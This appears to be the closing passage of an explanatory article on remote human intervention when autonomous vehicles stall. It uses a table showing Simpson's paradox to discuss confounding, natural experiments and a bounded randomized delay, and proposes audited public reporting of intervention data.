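| Place | Harm after intervention | Harm when left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Live lane | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Quiet street | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 9 of 9,000 (0.1%) |
| **All stalls** | **92 of 10,000 (0.92%)** | **29 of 10,000 (0.29%)** |

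Compared with waiting, intervening halves the risk in the live lane but doubles it on the quiet street. The combined totals make intervening look about three times as dangerous as waiting because nine-tenths of the interventions took place in live lanes. A critic could use those totals to condemn all remote help, and a company could defend itself with the live-lane figures while its staff went on intervening needlessly on quiet streets.

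Sorting stalls by location helps, but two stalls in similar lanes may still differ in ways that aren't recorded. A company can make a fairer comparison by using ordinary variation in waiting times. Whether an agent is free usually has little to do with how dangerous a stall is, so the company can compare similar stalls that got help after ten seconds with those that waited three minutes. It would have to exclude events such as blackouts, which both lengthen the queue and make the streets more dangerous.

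On quiet streets, a company could delay help by a minute for randomly chosen stalled cars, as long as nobody was in the car and an agent could end the delay at once. This would show how many cars free themselves and whether anyone is harmed during the wait. The experiment would be wrong in a live lane or after a collision.

Companies may reasonably want to protect trade secrets, and street recordings show people who never agreed to be filmed. Companies could still publish counts by type and location and have an independent auditor check a sample against the recordings. The California DMV can already demand details of all incidents of a given type when it investigates a safety problem. To judge interventions fairly, it would also need details of the cases in which nothing went wrong.
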